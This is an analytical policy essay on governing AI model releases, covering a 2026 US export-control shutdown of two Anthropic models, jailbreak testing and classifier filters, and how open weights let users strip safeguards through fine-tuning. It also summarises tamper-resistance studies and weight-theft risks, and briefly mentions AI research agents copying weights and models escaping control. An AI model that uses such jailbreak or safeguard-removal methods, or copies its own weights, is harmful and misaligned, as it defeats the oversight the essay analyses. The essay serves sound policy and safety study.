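A government can oversee a model's release in several ways. A notice rule requires the developer to tell officials or the public what it is about to release. In voluntary testing, a government institute examines the model with the developer's agreement and can only advise. A law can also require testing without giving anyone the power to block the release. Licensing goes further by keeping the model off the market until an official approves it. With a recall power, the government lets the release go ahead but can later order the developer to withdraw the model.

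### Gates in force in late 2026

| Place | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Voluntary federal testing and early access; California requires a published report | No dedicated federal recall law, though the government used export controls for this in June 2026 |
| European Union | Developers must assess and test models with systemic risk, but need no approval | The European Commission can evaluate models, restrict their market access and fine developers |
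| United Kingdom | Voluntary testing by the AI Security Institute | No dedicated recall law |
| China | Mandatory security assessment and filing for public services | The internet regulator can fine, suspend or blacklist a provider |

China has the strictest of these pre-release checks. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) reports that every AI service for the public must pass a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China before it launches. More than 700 models had completed the filing by the end of 2025. Graylin and Rosenwasser conclude that review before release is compatible with a fast-moving industry. The number of filings supports them on speed, but it doesn't show how well the reviewers detect dangerous abilities, and China's rules also control political content.

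The EU relies on enforcement after release. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models and restrict their access to the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million, and losing the European market might well cost more. But an American company barred from Europe could still sell the model elsewhere.

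### The American order of 2 June

President Trump's Executive Order 14409, published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), created a voluntary government review of up to 30 days before release. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified benchmark that covers only cyber abilities. A developer can ask whether its model qualifies. If it does, officials can also help choose the trusted partners that receive it after the review. Because of the benchmark's narrow scope, it could miss a model that is dangerous in biology but poor at hacking.

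The length of the review was a compromise. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, reports that a May draft allowed the government up to 90 days, while some industry officials wanted 14.

The order says its section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing of new AI models. Ten days later, the Commerce Department required licences for two of Anthropic's models under a different law.

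### The case of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software weaknesses. Anthropic opened Fable to the public with strong safeguards, and gave Mythos, which had fewer safeguards, only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company, the US government, the UK institute and several private organisations spent thousands of hours before the release looking for jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting Fable that get past its safeguards. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of harmful abilities.

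Xander Davies, who leads the UK institute's red team, wrote on release day that the team had obtained malicious answers to single questions within hours of getting access. After two more days, it could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of a malicious task (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The institute could publish its findings but had no power to delay the release.

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, also found a way past the safeguards. They got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon's concerns reached the US government.

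*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives the two sides' conflicting accounts of what followed. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said the government had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. Anthropic said the technique was narrow and had revealed only minor flaws that were already known. It also said the government had given it only verbal evidence.

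At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence to give any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to two of its models. Anthropic faced criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a republished Bloomberg report, quotes from the letter. Lutnick cited laws on technology that foreign military intelligence could use, but did not explain why these two models needed restricting. Anthropic disabled both that night.

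### Why the order shut out Americans too

The order applied to people who were neither US citizens nor lawful residents, and it took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

Passport checks on account holders would have solved only part of the problem, because many people use a model through another company's software, which sends their requests to Anthropic. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a guide by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, warns that the rule could also cover these indirect users. If a bank builds Fable into a tool for its staff, Anthropic knows the bank but probably not the nationality of the employee using the tool.

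The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Graylin and Rosenwasser write that up to 70 per cent of technical staff at the leading American laboratories are foreign-born, and conclude that such a ban locks out most of their engineers. This probably overstates the effect, since many foreign-born engineers are citizens or permanent residents. Rozenshtein points out that the restriction could still keep out some of the people needed to fix the problem.

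The restrictions also took a tool away from people who defend computer systems. More than 120 cybersecurity and technology professionals asked the government to lift them and commit to a new way of assessing AI risk, according to PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos*.

### Is using a hosted model an export?

Lutnick's order was an "is informed" letter, which tells one company privately that it needs an export licence. Commerce has regularly used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

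Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains the two legal provisions the letter relied on. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other allows Commerce to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The letter used the second provision to restrict people from every foreign country, including American allies.

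The central dispute is whether a company exports anything when someone sends a question to its hosted model and gets an answer, since the weights stay on the company's servers. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department advised companies that using software remotely was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that existing law did not already cover it.

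A foreign company can distil a model from its answers, but Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds that an unconvincing reason for the government to treat access as a transfer. Under existing rules, giving a foreigner in the US the machine-readable version of a program doesn't count as an export, even though an expert could work out the source code from it with a lot of effort.

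Rozenshtein describes a stronger argument for the government. Export law covers information needed to develop or use controlled items, which may include some cyber weapons, so it might cover a sufficiently dangerous answer from a model. But this argument supports banning only dangerous answers. To ban all access, the government would also have to show that Anthropic's filters couldn't be trusted to block those answers, and the two sides disagreed about that.

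On 18 June four members of the House, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick to ask whether Commerce had followed the legal process for controlling an emerging technology, whether other models had the same abilities, and what would get the order lifted (*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Five days later Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

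### How the order ended

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos to more than 100 American companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) adds that he reserved the right to change the list at any time. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable was available to the public again the next day.

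In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new filter. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the filter blocks more than 99 per cent of attempts to use the technique Amazon found, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Government researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

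Anthropic also gave the same tasks to other models. Several weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could write the same demonstration code, including Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if it is right, withdrawing Fable did little to keep this particular ability from attackers. The government may have been more worried about what a better jailbreak would unlock, since the underlying model was far more capable than Haiku.

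Recalling a hosted model works quickly, but it can damage foreign customers' confidence. European officials and other allies complained to Semafor about depending on decisions in Washington. The day after the shutdown, the Chinese company Z.ai released an open-weight model and advertised it as available across borders. A Japanese company promised "frontier capability without the risk of export controls".

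Graylin and Rosenwasser take these launches as evidence of lost trust. The launches do show that competitors saw an opportunity, but models take a long time to build, and Chinese open-weight models had been gaining users since late 2024. It is unclear how many customers left American companies because of the order.

### Who should decide, and on what grounds?

*Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) distinguishes two grounds for restricting a model. A government can restrict only models that let an adversary do something new, or it can restrict any model with a sensitive ability, whatever else is available. Anthropic's defence of Fable depends on the first approach, under which restrictions would be fairly rare. The second would cover many more models, because nearly every advanced model has some sensitive ability.

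Hoefer sees a good case for both approaches. Restricting an ability that everyone already has imposes burdens for little benefit. But nobody can take back a dangerous ability once it has spread, so a government that waits for proof may act too late. The second approach is also easier to administer, since officials don't need to know what every other model in the world can do. Hoefer notes that CAISI already tests advanced models, but there is no published standard for which results should lead to which restrictions.

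Anthropic objected more to the process than to the power. In its 12 June statement, it said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments under a statute that is transparent, fair, clear and based on technical facts. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued for such a power in an essay a few days earlier, with third-party assessments and protection against political favouritism. Anthropic also warned that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to justify recalling a model, the whole industry would have to stop releasing new models.

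Sacks accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety. He said the company had a chance to fix the problem voluntarily and the order was a last resort. Some critics of the order suspected the administration of singling Anthropic out, because the Pentagon was already in a legal fight with the company and no such order covered other developers' models with similar abilities. A statute that required written evidence, a deadline for fixing the problem and a right of appeal would help with both complaints, but officials would still have to judge how dangerous a particular jailbreak was.

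The system that followed has been less open than the one Anthropic asked for. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to partners whose names it had shared with the government, at the government's request. OpenAI called this a short-term step. By mid-July the White House was deciding which companies could use new models from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026).

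The administration finished its voluntary testing framework by the 1 August deadline but did not publish it. A coalition of groups from the left and right called for its release. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration later declined to hand over key documents, despite an agreement with a non-profit that had sued for them.

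Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*, calls the result a de facto licensing system. That is reasonable, because any company that considers refusing a "voluntary" review knows what happened to Anthropic. It makes sense to keep the cyber benchmark secret, since developers could otherwise train their models to do well or badly on it. It is harder to see why companies shouldn't know which models the rules cover and how long a review can take.

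In July two members of Congress proposed the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order developers to slow or shut down advanced models after catastrophic incidents, according to TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026). One of its sponsors, Ted Lieu, had signed the June letter questioning the order against Anthropic.

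### What a developer can do after release

The developer of a hosted model can act without waiting for an order. Every request passes through servers it controls, so it can monitor accounts, ban users, add filters, retrain the model, restrict who may use it or withdraw it.

Anthropic protects Fable with several of these measures because it doubts that any developer can make a model immune to jailbreaks. It trained the model to refuse dangerous requests. Smaller AI systems called classifiers also check requests and answers, and block any that look harmful. Anthropic set them to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that a jailbreak that gets slightly past the limit still doesn't reach the most dangerous abilities. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead.

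This caution blocks many harmless requests for each attack it stops, because attacks are rare. Suppose one request in 10,000 is part of an attack, and a filter blocks 99 per cent of attacks and 1 per cent of harmless requests. Out of a million requests, it would stop 99 attacks and 9,999 harmless requests. A developer that raises the margin of safety annoys more of its paying customers, so commercial pressure tends to favour a smaller margin.

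Developers also need to back up filters with monitoring, because an attacker who keeps repeating a technique that rarely works will probably get past the filter eventually. Hundreds of similar attempts leave a pattern in the records, and the developer can then close the account. This is why Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days, which it says creates real difficulties with customers. A banned user can still return under another name unless the developer checks identities.

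When a new jailbreak appears, the developer can update its filters for every user at once. Anthropic did this during the June shutdown, and has since invited outside researchers to report jailbreaks. It is also working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a scale for rating them. The ratings depend on how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. The technique Amazon found would score low on added ability.

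Developers can limit the most capable models to vetted organisations, as Anthropic did with Mythos, but the vetting may go wrong. Semafor reported that US officials were worried about Mythos partners with close links to China, apparently including a South Korean telecoms company.

Governments depend on developers to use these powers well. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, observes that companies are becoming gatekeepers for strategically important technology, although their commercial interests don't always match the public's. A government can order a withdrawal if a company won't act, but users keep the answers they already have, even after a complete shutdown. Anyone who had saved working attack code from Fable before 12 June, or thousands of answers for training another model, could still use them.

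## What is lost once weights are published?

The shutdown of two Claude models in June 2026 worked because Anthropic had kept the weights private. As Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights.

### The powers that end

The first thing lost is the developer's ability to recall a model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model. Outsiders found that the new version flattered users and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI went back to the old one. That August, OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which people have since downloaded from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. If that model had a similar fault, OpenAI could take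 down its own copy but could not delete the copies others had downloaded.

The developer also stops seeing who uses the model and for what, because a copy on a private machine sends no records back. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), developers can still look for clues, such as abuse of similar hosted models or modified versions that people upload publicly. These clues may reveal a type of misuse, but they rarely lead to a particular user.

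Bans stop working because nobody needs an account to use published weights. Someone the developer has banned from its own service can download them and keep using the model.

The developer of an open-weight model also cannot force a fix on every copy. When Anthropic trained a new filter for Fable, every user got it at once. With open weights, the developer can publish a corrected version, but each user decides whether to install it, and an attacker will keep the old one. Slow updates also cause accidents. Many products may be built on the same few open models, and Tse and colleagues warn that an uncorrected flaw in one of these models could make all the products built on it fail in the same way.

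Publishing the weights also lets users remove safeguards. Filters are separate programs that a user can leave out, and further training can remove the refusals trained into the weights. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards. Developers who fine-tune a model for a harmless purpose can also weaken its refusals by accident. A skilled team that removes the safeguards can publish the altered model, so others don't have to repeat the work. Modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

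A hosting company can label its model's output with a note in the file's metadata or with a watermark, a hidden pattern that software can detect. Someone running a private copy can turn off this labeling. Researchers have built watermarks into the weights, but fine-tuning can remove those too. Without labels, fact-checkers and online platforms find it harder to tell fake images and text from real ones.

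Finally, misuse becomes harder to trace. A hosted model's records may connect a harmful answer to an account and a payment card. With an open-weight model, investigators may be able to work out that a criminal used a modified version of Kimi K3, for example, since researchers can trace which model another was derived from using the weights alone, but that doesn't identify the criminal.

### A decision that can't be reversed

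Once a company publishes a model's weights, it can't make them private again. When nobody is sure how dangerous a model is, keeping the weights private leaves the company free to publish them later. Waiting also gives other people time to prepare, for example by patching software, so a model that is too risky to publish today may become safe to publish.

Z.ai, the Chinese company behind the GLM models, released GLM-5.3 in stages in August 2026. It first let vetted security partners test the model, then offered it as a hosted service, and published the weights after finishing its safety evaluations. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, from Thinking Machines, the American laboratory that makes the Inkling models, proposes similar stages, where the company chooses the most open option that the evidence supports at each step. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) also argues for a tiered approach based on demonstrated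 safety.

Waiting to publish the weights leaves researchers and defenders without the model in the meantime. Thinking Machines adds that the stages must move quickly, or what defenders learn will be out of date.

A decision to publish also has to remain sound after release. Better software and fine-tuning methods can make old weights more capable than they were at release. But the danger may also shrink as people fix the weaknesses the model could exploit, and it is hard to predict which effect will be larger.

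### What a leading model needs to run

Some obstacles to using a model remain after its weights are published, most obviously its size. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports the November release of one of the strongest open-weight models. 问舟's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (2026) reports that it ranked first among open-weight models and thirteenth overall on Agent Arena, which scores models on real users' tasks. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which about 104 billion are active for each token. Its weights take up 5.6 terabytes at two bytes per parameter, or about 1.4 terabytes at half a byte per parameter.

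Its predecessor, Kimi K3, has the same number of parameters and is a 1.56-terabyte download, as Willison (2026) notes in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. That fits on a 2-terabyte drive and takes about three and a half hours to copy over a one-gigabit connection. Running it is harder, because all the weights should fit in the chips' memory. The minimum is about one server with eight 288-gigabyte Nvidia B300 chips, which hold 2.3 terabytes in all. With older 80-gigabyte H100s, the weights alone would fill 20 chips, so in practice a user would need at least 24.

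No ordinary home computer can do this. But if an H100 rents for $2 an hour, 24 of them cost $48 an hour, which a small company or a criminal group can afford. Hardware is a weak barrier for anyone willing to rent, though renting leaves a record with the cloud firm. Hardware is no barrier to running smaller models, some of which run on a laptop.

Most people who want to use a model as large as Kimi K3 will probably go through a hosting firm. On the day Moonshot published the weights, seven firms offered the model through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI services, most at Moonshot's own prices. Each host can record requests, add filters and ban customers, much as a developer can with a model it hosts itself. But a customer banned by one host can try the other six, and some hosts may be in countries that don't cooperate.

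Licences give the developer some influence over the hosts. Kimi K3's licence requires companies that sell access to AI models to make a separate agreement with Moonshot if they and their affiliates earn more than $20 million over any 12 months. The purpose seems commercial, but a developer could use such an agreement to require safety checks. Licences bind firms that obey the law and can be sued, but criminals will ignore them. Tse and colleagues also report that people who modify and re-upload a model don't reliably keep the original restrictions.

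Platforms that distribute weights can also refuse to host a dangerous version. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Osborne and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that 1 per cent of the models on Hugging Face account for 99 per cent of downloads. A platform could therefore cover most downloads by checking a small share of its models, but a rarely downloaded model may still do harm if the few people who find it intend to misuse it.

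### Do safeguards survive modification?

Publishing weights would be much less risky if safeguards could survive whatever users did to the weights. Researchers have tried to train models that resist tampering, and developers of new defences often report that they withstand thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples. But Casper and colleagues find that when other teams test these defences, the best ones hold for only several hundred steps of further training. The more durable ones tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

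The most systematic test so far, *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tried nine kinds of tampering on each of 21 open-weight models, with 40 trials for each kind. The models had up to 8 billion parameters, and five were versions of one Llama model that other researchers had specially defended. A scoring program rated how fully each altered model complied with harmful requests, from 0 for no help to 1 for full compliance. An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90 per cent of its original score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, since a broken model is of little use to an attacker.

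In the worst case, all 21 models scored above 0.74, including the five with special defences. The score measures how readily a model helps more than how useful its help is, and an 8-billion-parameter model may contain little dangerous knowledge. Still, the result is evidence against relying on refusals after publication.

An alternative is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. For some of them, they first removed text related to biological weapons. A program searched each document for terms from a list and flagged any that contained two or more. More than 90 per cent of documents passed. In the strictest version, the researchers discarded every flagged document. In another, a small language model checked the flagged documents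 during the last part of training and restored those that seemed harmless. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing power used for training.

The filtered models did poorly on questions about the removed subjects but as well as before on everything else. O'Brien and colleagues then trained them further, for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, on the kind of text they had removed. This was more than ten times as much tampering as the best defences added after training could withstand, but the models still did poorly on those subjects.

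This is the most encouraging result in the field, but 300 million tokens is only about 1/1,800 of the original training data. By the usual rule, training on that many more tokens takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or roughly nine hours on one H100, which would cost less than $20 at $2 an hour. A determined attacker could afford far more, so the protection depends partly on how hard it is to collect the right text. Casper and colleagues say nobody yet knows how much of an obstacle that is.

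Filtering also doesn't help when the user supplies the missing knowledge. The filtered models could answer the dangerous questions if given a relevant document, and many models can now search the web for one. Other defences reduced this problem, but none withstood the strongest combined attacks in the study.

Developers have had less success with filtering in large models. When OpenAI trained gpt-oss, it roughly halved the data in several biology-related datasets. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without this reduction, and found little difference in biology. One likely reason is that half the material was still enough to learn from.

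Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from later stages of Kimi K3.1 Pro's training so it could publish the weights. *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* (2026), a Korean summary of the company's announcement, reports that the model's score on Moonshot's own test of exploiting software weaknesses fell from 90.5 to 81.0 per cent. The failure rate doubled, but the model could still do most of the tasks.

The removal came late, because Moonshot built K3.1 Pro from the already trained Kimi K3. Hacking may also be harder to filter out than biology. Much of biology consists of specific facts from particular documents, while finding a software flaw draws on general programming skill, which Moonshot wants its model to have. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that the model scored 65.7 per cent on a demanding coding test, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4.

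### Testing for the worst case

Safeguards may not last, so a developer deciding whether to publish a model needs to know what it could do without them. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues at the company tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. They assumed an attacker with technical skill and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but not enough to build such a model from scratch. They used OpenAI's own training methods to produce a version that almost never refused, then trained it to do as well as possible in biology and hacking.

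OpenAI compared the altered gpt-oss with o3, a hosted model it had judged to be below its "High" level of risk. For biology, "High" means that a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. The altered gpt-oss did slightly better than o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and worse on the other three. It also did worse than o3 at hacking. In outside tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it matched o3 on average and scored about 3 to 5 points higher than the open-weight DeepSeek R1 with web access. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss did not reach "High" even after this training, and published the model.

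METR (2025) reviewed the method beforehand but did not assess whether OpenAI should publish the weights. When Casper and colleagues surveyed the field, they knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported this kind of test. Thinking Machines has since run one on Inkling, a 975-billion-parameter model. The company trained a version to comply with harmful requests and found that this version gave no more help with weapons or hacking than open-weight models already available. Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before release, covering dangerous abilities, general misuse, vulnerable users and attempts to escape human control, and found no meaningful added risk.

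These tests are much more informative than counting how often the published version refuses, but they give only a lower limit on the danger, because an attacker may later find a better method. They also get harder as models improve, because the company has to prevent theft of the version it made as dangerous as possible.

### The added danger

Both companies justified publication partly by marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond that of existing models and other tools. If someone can get the same help from a search engine or last year's open-weight model, keeping a new model private prevents little harm and gives up the benefits of publishing it.

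How much gpt-oss added depends on what it is compared with. Wallace and colleagues used a version of o3 that didn't refuse, as a stand-in for what an attacker might get by jailbreaking the public model. This makes o3 look more available than it was, because the public had only the guarded version. The comparison with other open-weight models is fairer on that point, but Wallace and colleagues gave only gpt-oss the extra training. They acknowledge that this understates what the other models could do, so it probably exaggerates how much gpt-oss added.

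Small increases in risk can also add up. Suppose each new model increases what attackers can do by 5 per cent, which its developer considers acceptable. After 15 such releases, attackers can do about twice as much as before (1.05¹⁵ ≈ 2.1), even though no single decision looked reckless. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to review the cumulative trend periodically. A fixed limit on the total danger would address the problem more directly, but once reached, it would stop the next developer from publishing a model barely different from an older one that remains in circulation.

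### What people gain

Open weights have large benefits, many of which come from the same loss of control. A company running its own copy of an open-weight model could keep working through a shutdown like the one in June, when Anthropic's customers had to find another model. No government or developer can take the copy away, raise its price or replace it with a version that works less well for that company. This may be the main attraction for countries without a leading AI developer.

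Outsiders can check an open-weight model for flaws and compare its behaviour with what the developer claims. Safety researchers can also examine what happens inside it, which they usually can't do through a chat window. Thinking Machines says work on open weights showed how shallow trained refusals are, a weakness that also matters for hosted models. The worst-case tests and *Deep Ignorance* came from people with full access to weights, and most researchers will get that access only if someone publishes the weights.

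Open-weight models also help protect privacy, because a hospital or law firm can run one on its own machines without sending its records to an AI company. They can also work where the internet connection is poor. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) adds that open-weight models are often cheaper, and that companies like being able to train them for specific tasks while keeping their data private.

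Commercial developers may neglect languages with few speakers or little funding, and open weights let local people adapt models to these languages themselves. Linåker and colleagues interviewed 17 developers from 14 open-model projects, whose motives included wider access, open science, regional AI industries and better language coverage. One earlier project, BLOOM, had more than 1,000 contributors from 66 countries.

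Open weights also help new companies compete. According to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026), Thinking Machines used data generated by open models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.5, in the final phase of training Inkling. Defenders benefit too, because they can adapt a model to find weaknesses in their own software without an AI company's approval.

Some of these benefits are smaller than supporters suggest. A small hospital can't easily run a model that needs eight of the newest chips, though it may manage with a smaller one. Publishing weights also reveals little about how the developer made the model. Willison (2026), in *Inkling*, found almost nothing of interest in the documentation of that model's training data, so outsiders who test Inkling still can't check what it learned from. Some benefits don't require publication. Thinking Machines' Tinker service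 lets customers fine-tune a model on the company's servers, where the company can still watch for misuse and cut off access. This suits many businesses and researchers, but not those who need to keep their data on their own systems or want independence from the company.

### More cautious thresholds for open release

In a framework published in November 2026 by Z.ai and the safety organisation Concordia AI, Tse and colleagues acknowledge both the benefits and the dangers of open weights. They mainly recommend that developers treat an open-weight model as dangerous at a somewhat lower level of capability than a hosted one. The developer of a hosted model can watch users and block some of the harm, while an open-weight model reaches everyone at once, including people able to modify it.

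Tse and colleagues propose that developers assess where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do after the best available fine-tuning, and how well society can withstand the harm. A model is too dangerous to publish when the combined risk from the first three exceeds what society can absorb. A model that is too dangerous this year could therefore be acceptable in two years if defences improve enough.

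The result puts a model in one of three zones. A green-zone model poses a broadly acceptable danger even if someone removes its safeguards, so the developer can publish it. A yellow-zone model needs a restricted or staged release, such as access for vetted researchers. For a red-zone model, the developer suspends the release. If a published model later turns out to belong in the red zone, the developer can't recall it, so other people have to strengthen their defences.

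How much testing a model needs also depends on how it compares with the best hosted models. Tse and colleagues ask for the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit for models that exceed the best hosted ones, and much lighter checks for models well behind them. This keeps the burden off small projects, most of which will never come near the frontier.

Z.ai has a commercial interest in publishing weights, which makes its support for stricter thresholds somewhat more credible. But the framework doesn't specify how much lower the thresholds should be, and it leaves the developer to judge its own model. Two companies could follow it honestly and reach opposite decisions. It also omits the risk that a model escapes human control, because Tse and colleagues found no substantial evidence that publication increases this risk. That may change as models become more capable, since a developer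 can shut down a misbehaving hosted model but not thousands of private copies.

### Theft

If someone steals the weights of a hosted model, the developer loses nearly all the control it would lose by publishing them. It can't recall the stolen copy, watch how the thief uses it or add a filter. Unlike publication, theft gives the public none of the benefits, and fewer people have the model, at least until the thief sells or leaks it. But those people are more likely than average to misuse it.

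In some ways theft is worse than publication. A developer that publishes weights can choose a weaker model, remove some dangerous abilities and warn defenders in advance. A thief can take the company's most capable model before anyone has tested it properly, perhaps in a version for staff that never refuses requests, and the company may not find out for months.

There is little public evidence on how well AI companies protect their weights, partly because publishing the details would help thieves. Anthropic has reduced standing access to weights, which is a good sign, but the July break-out at OpenAI, which reached the company's internal systems, gives some reason for concern.

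Giving fewer people direct access to the weights is one of the simpler protections. Redwood Research's *The Thinking Machines Tinker API is good news for AI control* points out that a service like Tinker would let a company's own researchers run many kinds of experiments without handling the weights. AI systems that do research for the company, which might otherwise copy the weights, could also run experiments this way.

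The size of the weights file can also help prevent theft. If a company limited outgoing data to 1.4 megabits a second on servers holding a model as large as Kimi K3, copying the weights over the network would take more than three months, giving security staff time to notice. A busy service might need a higher limit to send answers to customers, and a network limit will not stop an employee with access to the machines from leaving with a hard drive.

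## Can the release of open-weight models still be governed?

The United States has written one general export control on model weights, and it exempted all published weights. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, or AI Diffusion Rule, which mostly concerned chips but also required a licence to export the weights of the largest closed models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The rule also exempted closed models weaker than the best open-weight model, since a foreign buyer could download the better model instead.

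The exemption followed an old principle that American export regulations generally don't cover software or technical information that anyone can freely obtain. The Commerce Department also judged that the benefits of open-weight models outweighed their risks at the time, partly because the best of them were behind the best closed models. As a result, a company needed permission to send its weights to a restricted buyer, but it could lawfully publish them for anyone to download, including that buyer.

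In May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, President Trump's Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. The department objected to the burden on American companies and the limits on chip sales to friendly countries. Its objections had little to do with model weights.

### Kimi K3 and the debate in Washington

The exemption looked riskier once an open-weight model came close to the best closed ones. The Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and said it would publish the weights on 27 July. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, reports that independent evaluators ranked it third on one general index, second on another and first at building web pages. Moonshot said the model still trailed the most powerful proprietary models.

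Days before Moonshot was due to release the weights, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused it of building an internal platform to distil American models covertly and on a large scale, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions or a place on the Entity List were possible. American companies may not supply organisations on that list without a licence. No American law let officials stop a Chinese company from publishing its own weights, so they could only threaten consequences for Moonshot and for the companies that used its model.

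The distillation charge matters because it affects what a restriction could achieve. If Kimi K3's abilities come mainly from American models, stopping the copying would hold back the next Chinese model. Dean Ball, who heads strategic futures at OpenAI, doubted that distillation could explain Kimi K3's performance. So did Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, who thinks distillation is becoming less important as training methods change. Ball's view carries some weight because it runs against the interest of his employer, which would probably gain from restrictions on a cheap competitor. Neither claimed that Moonshot had done no distilling. The most direct remedy for distillation is for American developers to find and close the accounts used for it. Punishing Moonshot afterwards might deter others, but it would not make Kimi K3 any less capable.

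On 24 July Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations published a letter warning the government against broad restrictions on open models. According to Lawfare, the ideas being discussed by then included making companies liable for hosting Chinese models. The signatories had commercial reasons to object, since Nvidia sells the chips that run these models and Microsoft rents out the computers. Commercial pressure also came from the other side. Uren cites a source close to the administration, quoted by Axios, as saying that leading AI companies or their allies lobby for a ban on open-weight models every three to five months.

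A Tech Policy Press article criticizing the industry's campaign agrees that banning open models is a terrible idea, but says this doesn't justify exempting their developers from the duties to reduce risk that other developers face. The letter responded to talk of bans and sanctions, and the case against those is much stronger than the case against requiring, for example, a worst-case test before release.

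Moonshot released Kimi K3 on schedule. *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026) describes it as the largest open-weight model up to then and reports that Moonshot also published software for running it efficiently.

### China's draft export licence

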